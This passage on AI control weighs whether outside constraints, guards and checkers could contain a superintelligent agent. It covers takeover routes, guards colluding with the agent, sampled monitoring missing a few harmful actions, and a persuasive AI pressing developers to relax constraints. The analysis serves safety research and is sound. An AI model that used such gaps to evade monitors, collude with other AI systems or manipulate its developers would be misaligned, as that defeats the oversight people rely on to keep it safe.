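Some people who work on AI alignment doubt that any of these measures would contain a superintelligent agent, one far more capable than people at almost everything. The agent might think of plans that no human would, so people couldn't block them in advance. Human reviewers also might not recognise a plan as it was carried out until it was too late to stop it. These skeptics suspect that only another superintelligent agent could keep it from having a way to take over.

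Another problem with relying on superintelligent guards is that they could cooperate with the agent to take over. This case corresponds to the row in the table of approvals where the second reviewer always agrees with the first, and adding more guards of the same kind wouldn't help.

The opposing argument is that constraints make a catastrophe harder to cause, even if none of them is perfect. An AI would need more capability to take over with constraints than without them, because blocking its easiest plan forces it to use a harder one. Every AI makes mistakes and has limits, and if the required level of capability is high, the first very capable systems are more likely to fall below it than above it. Finding a loophole in a constraint is therefore only weak evidence against using constraints, because people can close it and the next loophole may be harder to use.

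This argument was originally about limits written into an AI's goals, such as a spending cap or a one-year deadline. It works better for limits enforced by an outside component, because they don't depend on the AI accepting them.

One weakness is that capability may rise from X to Y very quickly. OpenAI's models went from never breaking into the UK AI Security Institute's hardest test network to breaking in on every completed run. Another is that the constraints that raise Y most may also make the AI much less useful. For example, an AI that can plan only a minute ahead is safer but can't run a long project. Developers would then be tempted to relax the constraints, and a persuasive AI could encourage them to.

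A component can enforce a single rule on a superintelligence without being superintelligent itself. For example, a correct 300-line proof checker rejects a false proof however intelligent the proof's author is. A component can also check every action, while guards may inspect only a sample. If guards inspect one action in 1,000 and an agent needs only five harmful actions, the guards have a 99.5% chance (0.999⁵) of missing all five. The component checks all five, but it can block only those that break its rule.

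A takeover could use any route, and nobody can write a rule against a plan that no human can think of. The only defense is to reduce the number of routes by limiting what the agent can do and whom it can talk to. So the case for constraints is strong for an agent that can do very little and weak for one with a command line, an internet connection and a hundred colleagues. The value of constraints then depends largely on how useful a tightly confined superintelligence would be. One that could output only formal proofs might still be very useful to mathematicians, and a small checker could verify the proofs before anyone reads them.
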